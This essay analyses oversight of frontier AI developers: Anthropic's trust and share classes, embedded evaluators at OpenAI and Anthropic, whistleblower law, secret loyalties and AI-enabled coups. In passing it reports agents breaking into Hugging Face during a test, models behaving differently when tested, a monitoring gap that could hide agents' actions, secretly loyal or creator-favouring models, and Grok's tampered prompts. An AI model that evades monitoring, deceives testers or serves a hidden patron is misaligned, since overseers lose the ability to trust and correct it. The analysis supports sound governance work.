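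The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their successors to one-year terms. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist who had just joined. One seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nobody has suggested that he did anything improper as a trustee, but the rule against financial interests works less well if trustees can hope for a job at the company they oversee.

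The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. The directors it chooses would have to outvote the rest of the board, and in early October 2026 they did not have a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the board seat by seat. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so if the board had split along those lines over releasing a model, Amodei would have decided. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the vacancy.

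Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus sets out five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters | No |
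| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than founders | Limited matters only | No |

The founders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Each founder still in the group has one vote on how to use the Class F share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. If the group decides by simple majority, four people can outvote every public shareholder and choose the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Selling more shares to the public won't reduce their control, because the 50.1 per cent stays fixed.

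The founders' votes protect the mission from investors who would like Anthropic to take more risks for profit, but they also protect the founders from anyone who comes to doubt them. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". An investor who isn't sure of this can't do anything about it except sell.

The trust is therefore the strongest check on the founders, so the rules for changing it matter a lot. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the experiment failed. Anthropic did not publish the agreement that contained the exact terms. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust under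 the new structure, and the employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

If that reading is right, Anthropic has given its developers a legal way to overrule their overseers, which OpenAI's staff did in 2023 by threatening to leave. This may be sensible, because a trust that had lost the confidence of nearly everyone at the company couldn't run it anyway, and charitable employees may care about the mission more than most. But the trust is supposed to oversee largely the same people who can overrule it. It would be most useful if the founders and staff all wanted to press ahead with something dangerous, but then they could remove its powers.

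*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German, also called the trust opaque because its rules were secret. loops pointed out that a second unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might bind the trust to appoint certain directors. To thezvi, the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That is fair, since its members include a central banker and an astrophysicist but no specialist in controlling AI. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also saw nothing in the prospectus that clearly requires management to defer to the board before releasing a dangerous model.

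The company must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This right is useful because nobody could reverse such a transfer. With enough time, the trustees could replace their directors with people willing to vote against it.

### Companies with one controller

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's founders to earlier tech founders with dual-class shares. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 per cent of the shares but has about 61 per cent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He would win a vote on his dismissal even if every other shareholder voted against him. Meta has no trust or foundation with seats on its board, so Anthropic's structure gives outsiders more power than Meta's does.

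Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. He set up xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC found that it had dropped that status by May 2024, a few months before he filed the federal lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public purpose. His complaint as a client of OpenAI may still have been justified, but xAI's change of status shows how little the legal form binds a company whose owner can change it.

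A controller like Zuckerberg or Musk hardly faces the first principal–agent problem at the top, because he is both the client and the chief developer. He still has to trust his engineers. The other investors have to trust him, and they have fewer remedies against him than OpenAI's board had against Altman.

Google DeepMind is closer to the case Bostrom had in mind, because Google bought the developer, an independent London company called DeepMind, in 2014. For years afterwards, DeepMind's leaders asked for a more independent legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's. They argued that a single corporation shouldn't control such powerful technology. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stayed and now runs the combined group.

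### Who has overruled a developer, and at what cost

Google had less trouble overruling DeepMind than OpenAI's board had when it tried to overrule Altman. Google owned DeepMind and paid for its computers, but it also had an easier task. DeepMind's leaders wanted something only Google could grant, so Google just had to refuse. OpenAI's directors tried to take away something the staff already had, while a rich partner was ready to give it back. The attempt lasted four days, and most of the directors lost their seats.

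The attorneys general were in a position more like Google's. OpenAI needed them to agree, or at least not to object, because SoftBank, one of its biggest investors, could cut its planned investment by $10 billion or more if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of 2025. Either official could have delayed the restructuring in court past that deadline. They kept the foundation in control, using little beyond their staff's time. They did not stop the restructuring, and if they had demanded more, OpenAI might have chosen to fight them in court.

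Musk had a little of the same power in 2017, when OpenAI still wanted his money. He refused to give more unless it stayed a nonprofit. The founders didn't make him chief executive, and within two years they had found a much richer backer in Microsoft. A threat to withhold money works only while the developer can't get it elsewhere. By 2026 Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so an investor's threat to stop funding it would have little effect for some time.

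Google and the attorneys general succeeded on matters of ownership and control, when the developers needed their consent. Privacy regulators have gone further and interrupted the developers' work. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy until late April. In June 2024, Meta paused training on European users' posts at the Irish regulator's request. Both cases concerned personal data rather than dangerous abilities, and neither stopped the company's work outside Europe. There seems to be no public case of a donor, investor, foundation or trust making one of these companies stop training or releasing a system against its leaders' wishes. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust now have some of the powers needed to try, but they would first have to know that something was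 wrong, and most of their information comes from the people they would be overruling.

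## Can outside evaluators and employees show what a developer is doing?

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust would learn more if they had a source of information besides the company's leaders, which could be an outside evaluator or the staff. But a developer may not invite back an evaluator who finds a problem, and an employee who reports one may lose her job, so a client has to ask whether either is free to be candid.

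### When factories pay their own auditors

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth about the people who pay them comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there likely to pollute heavily have had to send the state's pollution regulator an annual audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure its emissions. On paper, the auditors had good reason to be honest, because the regulator recertified them every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) for an audit, which at most plants was less than it would have cost to take the readings properly.

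Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied all 473 plants that had to get audits from private firms in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for the new system, and the rest carried on as before. The researchers picked an auditor at random for each plant in the new system. The auditor got a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from an independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat about a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

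Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely put a plant's emissions below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80 per cent. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), presumably because they expected the regulator to see more accurate figures. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes hardest.

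Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and told the truth more often under the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from finding more honest auditors. The regulator didn't have to learn what the auditors wanted, because the new system changed what they gained by lying.

A one-in-five chance of a repeat visit will probably catch anyone who cheats regularly. An auditor who invents ten readings has only about a one-in-ten chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰), if the checks are independent. Repeat visits at this rate are much less useful against someone like Bostrom's Dr. Eason, who has to cheat only once.

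The researchers made all these changes together, so they can't tell from the experiment which mattered most, though they found other evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. AI differs from factory pollution in at least two relevant ways. The checkers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same spot, but there is no agreed way to measure how careful an AI developer has been. The Gujarat regulator could also fine or close a plant, while most evaluators of AI companies can do little more than publish.

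### How evaluators got inside

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders mostly tested finished or nearly finished models, and developers had a large say in what the outsiders published. The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies rather than single models, and each company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose.

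Another weakness of outside tests is that models can increasingly tell a test from real use and adapt their behaviour to it, according to *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. An evaluator is more likely to notice the difference in behaviour if they can also see how the developer trained the model and what the model does in daily use inside the company.

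In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, look through its records of the incident. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed making such access permanent in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every leading AI company would host a team of "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

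Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison helps explain the evaluators' access but is misleading about their power. A bank supervisor works for the state, and the bank can't remove her, while the evaluators are at an AI company because it agreed to have them. Anthropic concedes that the parallel isn't perfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

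President Trump then gave the idea official support. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page, voluntary accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", CNBC (2026) reports. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A short visit by an auditor would probably satisfy it, though that is far less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

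### The terms each company offered

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's part directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long run it would prefer money from a common pool or from government, which is close to what the Gujarat researchers did.

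Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, along with plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff to use Claude. On the day Anthropic named Faculty, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what should count as independence. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and should take no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. Nobody has shown that Faculty's staff would hide a problem, but Accenture has a whole line of business to lose, far more than the fee of about $500 that an auditor in Gujarat risked by annoying a plant's managers.

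METR looks more independent and has better terms. On 15 October, Anthropic said that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to Clubic, Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents or practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR may say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

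METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. Donors recently promised it about $71 million. Critics still question its independence. Former White House adviser David Sacks, for example, points to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff.

OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. Transluce studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means working out what is going on inside a model. The terms vary a good deal, even within one company:

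| Evaluator | Subject and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; ongoing | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legal advice or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | More limited | Only with Anthropic's approval |
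| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice; four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; a second study under discussion | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
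| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks, and about eight more planned for 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, some researchers | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff can use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Faults that appear during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

The blogger thezvi gives the fullest account of OpenAI's terms, quoting the announcements at length. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main readers will be the researchers it is helping. He also notes that The Information reported OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had said no.

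Apollo's rules about conversations with staff are the most revealing. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the report. This is a real protection because readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. But if someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

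### "Employee-like access"

Many safety researchers said that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff send each other messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee on those terms. thezvi's main complaint is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the visiting team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

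OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to staff who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the company's commitments under the White House accord. According to thezvi, the announcement didn't mention Altman's promise.

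OpenAI is right that nobody has settled the standards, but Anthropic had none to follow either when it agreed to much broader terms a month earlier with METR, one of the same evaluators. A better defence is that these are first-phase projects with competent groups, and that no law forced OpenAI to agree to any of them. thezvi makes both points and hopes the pilots will lead to something closer to the promise. The next round of agreements should show whether they do.

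The two companies' arrangements have little in common with the new system in Gujarat. The developers choose their evaluators, who are not paid from a common fund. OpenAI's four assessors also work on different questions, so Transluce is unlikely to find a mistake that Apollo makes. To get something like Gujarat's repeat visits, a client could ask a second team to redo a random part of the first team's work. That would cost more, and the developer would have to let in more outsiders when it already worries that evaluators will carry its secrets to rivals.

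Some lawmakers want governments to license evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, provides for licensed "independent verification organizations". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two state bills on such organisations in September. Andrew Freedman's policy group Fathom came up with the idea, and he told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for income might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is probably right, but the auditors in Gujarat were all licensed and still rubber-stamped under the old system. A licence seems unlikely to help much if the developer can still choose the evaluator and pay the fee.

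*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, along with testing and audits. The requirement would at least stop a company from sending evaluators away after a bad report.

### What the first evaluators found

The first results came from a trial that began before Amodei's essay. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and the researchers' laptops never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

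This is good evidence that access matters, because someone who could only send questions to a finished model would have had little chance of finding faults in OpenAI's monitoring. But the public has to take a lot on trust. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from that summary, and the researchers couldn't reveal what it had removed. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked this.

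Evaluators may also have more material than they can read. According to Mother Jones, the researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for their report on the Hugging Face break-in. They had so many records that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it will probably keep needing this help. That gives it an agency problem of its own, because it relies on systems it can't fully check to find out what other systems have been doing.

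### The price of speaking out

Employees know things that outside evaluators wouldn't think to ask about, but their employer can punish them for speaking up. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The shares in effect served as a bond that protected the company from its own employees, at the expense of any client who hoped to hear from them.

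Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left that spring because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company later, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. His criticism deserves more attention than most, because someone who mainly wanted money would have signed away the right to criticise and kept the equity.

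Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then found his signature on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take the shares back. The signature is strong evidence he approved the documents, but it doesn't prove he had read the clause or meant anyone to use it. Altman later said that OpenAI had removed both the power to cancel the shares and the duty to keep quiet in May that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

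In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that AI staff who wanted to speak up had no whistleblower protection. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes their view that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking by their employer, but much of what worried these employees was legal.

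California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has filled part of that gap since January 2026. A developer may not stop a safety employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish her for doing so. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The same protection covers reports of breaches of SB 53. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also give staff a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company.

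The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may have to rely on older laws. It covers reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't mention reports to outside evaluators or journalists.

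The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers across the country, including contractors. They could report a failure to deal with a serious danger to regulators or members of Congress, even if nobody had broken a law. The bill doesn't include outside evaluators like METR among the recipients of these reports.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

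This omission became important around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni says he worked on that investigation too.

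Balesni and Korbak both link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, and denies sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

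OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter described. It also said that the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never fired anyone for that. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full. OpenAI didn't identify the information the three had mishandled, saying it generally keeps such matters private.

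Each side's account fits what is publicly known. If the researchers gave METR trade secrets that it had no right to see, OpenAI would have had good reason to dismiss them and would not want to describe the secrets in public. But a company that wanted to get rid of awkward researchers could say the same. The researchers have lost their jobs and have reason to describe their own conduct favorably. Korbak doesn't entirely accept the reason he says OpenAI gave him. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

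If California law covers his job, his two explanations would have different consequences under SB 53. A conversation with METR isn't a protected report, but a warning to his managers might be, if he had good reason to think it revealed a specific danger of catastrophe. If it was, OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed him anyway.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. If ten people know about a problem and each would report it with a probability of 30 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 97 per cent. If fear reduces each person's probability to 5 per cent, that chance falls to 40 per cent. A clear written rule about what staff may tell evaluators, even a strict one, would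 probably help, because people could then report a problem without guessing whether it would end their careers.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and several safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations, and it signed with the four assessors about five weeks later. All three thought the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. Balesni recalled that auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access in the week he left. He had asked colleagues why this needed negotiating when Altman had already promised it in public, and nobody had a good answer.

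### From conduct to motive

An evaluator with good access can find out a lot about what a developer has done. Apollo, for example, plans to check whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting human control, and whether any model tried to subvert human control while OpenAI's staff were using it. The training data and the logs should provide evidence about both. But Apollo is looking for models that work against their developers' intentions. A model with a secret loyalty to one of its developers would be doing what that developer intended, so it might not count as a failure.

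METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models comes closer to the question of motive. From mid-August to late October, METR analysed internal data and interviewed staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated in its 5 November report that Anthropic was getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own help was a large part of the reason. METR's staff disagreed about some details. Anthropic removed a lot from the report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details would have shown rivals how to speed up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

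During these eleven weeks, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He may have been alarmed by what he saw in his own company, and his essay gives faster progress as its first reason. He may also have thought that talk of caution would please investors shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Or perhaps he sincerely wants to slow down, but only if his rivals do. METR's figures fit all three explanations. An evaluator who stays for years could learn more, for instance by seeing what Anthropic does when slowing down would mean losing a large contract.

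Internal messages are probably better evidence of motive than training records, because people often tell colleagues why they want something. The lack of evaluator access to Slack at OpenAI is therefore more serious than it may appear. But staff who know that an evaluator can read their messages may have awkward conversations elsewhere.

A court can demand messages that people wrote before they expected anyone else to read them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called 80 incidents of "loss of control". He also alleged that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is partly a claim about what its leaders want. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers may get the kind of private papers that Musk's lawyers got from Greg Brockman.

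## Could one insider or leader secretly make the system serve himself?

Bostrom's Dr. Eason betrays his client by rewriting part of a goal system. He would have to work differently today, because the most advanced AI systems have no passage of code that sets their goals. Developers train them on enormous collections of examples, and whatever aims a system has are spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that this makes tampering harder to find. Altered training examples may leave no obvious trace in the finished model, whereas security software can flag an altered line of code.

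### What counts as a secret loyalty

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific actor, such as a company executive or a hostile state, without its operators, auditors and users knowing. If a company openly trains a model to recommend its own products, the model isn't secretly loyal, and customers can decide whether to put up with that.

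Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, explains that loyalties vary in how many situations activate them and how far the model chooses its own actions. The crudest model takes one fixed action in response to one particular cue. The most worrying looks for ways to help its beneficiary wherever it is working, which is what "serve Dr. T. R. Eason" would mean in a superintelligence.

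Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme like this for somebody, but might gain them soon. Kwon and colleagues say people can already give freely downloadable models simpler secret loyalties, which auditors miss if they can only question the model. Nobody seems to have demonstrated a loyalty that involves scheming, which would matter most.

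A model may also favour its maker without anyone planning it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some AI systems specifically play down their own creators' controversies, although developers publicly promise fairness or neutrality. An executive could have ordered this, or staff could have unknowingly favoured flattering answers during training. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates deliberately inserted loyalties from a model's other possible hidden motives. A client should do the same, because only a deliberate loyalty means that someone betrayed the project and needs to be identified.

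### The technician, the senior researcher and the chief executive

A junior employee faces the most obstacles. He needs access to the training process, colleagues review his changes, and he can't order anyone to ignore what he is doing.

A senior researcher designs the training and reviews other people's changes, so colleagues are less likely to question his own. He may also work with versions of a model without the public version's safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that researchers often use such versions for testing, and that people in the industry worry about what a malicious insider could do with them.

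The chief executive may not know how to train a model, but he can tell somebody else to do it. He can grant exceptions to the security rules and give an odd request a respectable reason, such as a confidential project for a government. Groves ordered his own security officers to clear Oppenheimer, and a chief executive has much the same power over the staff who are meant to check him.

One leader can pose as much risk as all the technical staff combined. If a company has 1,000 technical staff, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to make the system secretly serve him and, thanks to good security, a 1 per cent chance of succeeding if he tries, the risk from all of them together is about 1 per cent. A chief executive with a 2 per cent chance of trying and a 50 per cent chance of succeeding adds another 1 per cent by himself. Nobody knows the real figures, but in this example a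 client that spent its whole security budget on the technical staff would leave half the risk untouched.

### Doing without helpers

Leaders who want to abuse their power have usually needed other people's help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is based on this point. Someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn others. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Employees can check a company's leaders in a similar but milder way. In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision to fire Sam Altman by threatening to leave, and they could in principle use the same threat against a chief executive.

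Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI able to do these people's jobs would weaken the check in several ways. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Leaders of an AI project could give their systems secret loyalties that would stay hidden while an army tested and adopted the systems. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until the group was strong enough to take over. Only the second route depends on secret loyalties, so a client that could rule them out would still have to worry about a leader whose AI workforce openly obeys him.

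AI companies have already moved some way towards such a workforce. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at a time in August 2026, and by November Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code the company adopted. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so people read roughly one in every one or two million of all records.

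Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI agents with bad aims of their own, but a disloyal leader would benefit from the same arrangement. An engineer who received a strange instruction might ask a colleague about it, but if an agent receives it, the record will probably be one of millions that no person reads. People at these companies still set the general direction of research and decide whether to release a model, but those who make the release decisions are senior and include the chief executives.

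Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to adopt and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, to audit their systems for secret loyalties, and to share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They want governments to supervise the companies more closely, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. Using several suppliers helps because one conspirator is unlikely to corrupt every company's models. A government could have one supplier's model check another's work, though this would help less if one company got far ahead of the rest.

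In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic notes that seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to refuse to help with one, as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This could restore some of the lost protection. But whoever controls the training can train Claude to stop refusing, or use an internal version that was never trained to refuse.

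There are good reasons to doubt that such a coup is close. A company's chief executive has no army, and a government can keep people in charge of its weapons even if software could do the job. The need for human helpers was never a very reliable safeguard, since plenty of dictators have found enough of them. The usurper would also have to trust his machine. If he hasn't solved what Bostrom calls the second principal–agent problem, he may discover too late that the system was serving neither him nor his client. That risk should deter a cautious person, but perhaps not one convinced that his engineers have solved the problem.

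### What happened to Grok

The best-known real cases are much smaller and involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They mostly concern Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. Staff can change a prompt in minutes without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the company had reversed it. He said that the employee, whom he didn't name, had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture.

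Early on 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, the same explanation it had given in February, as The Decoder (2025) notes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI admitting that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". xAI promised extra checks and published Grok's prompts, but didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

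So outsiders know what Grok did, and xAI has confirmed that somebody changed its instructions. Babuschkin's word is their only source on who made the February change and why, and they have no comparable account for May. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa in public, which led some people to suspect him, but no public evidence shows that he ordered either change or knew of it beforehand. An employee might equally have wanted to please him without being told to. Employees who edit a system to serve their boss may be more common than Bostrom's technician, who edits it to serve himself, and a background check would give no reason to exclude such employees.

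The May change was also easy to catch because Grok brought up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. If the same instruction had affected only answers about South Africa, users might have taken much longer to notice.

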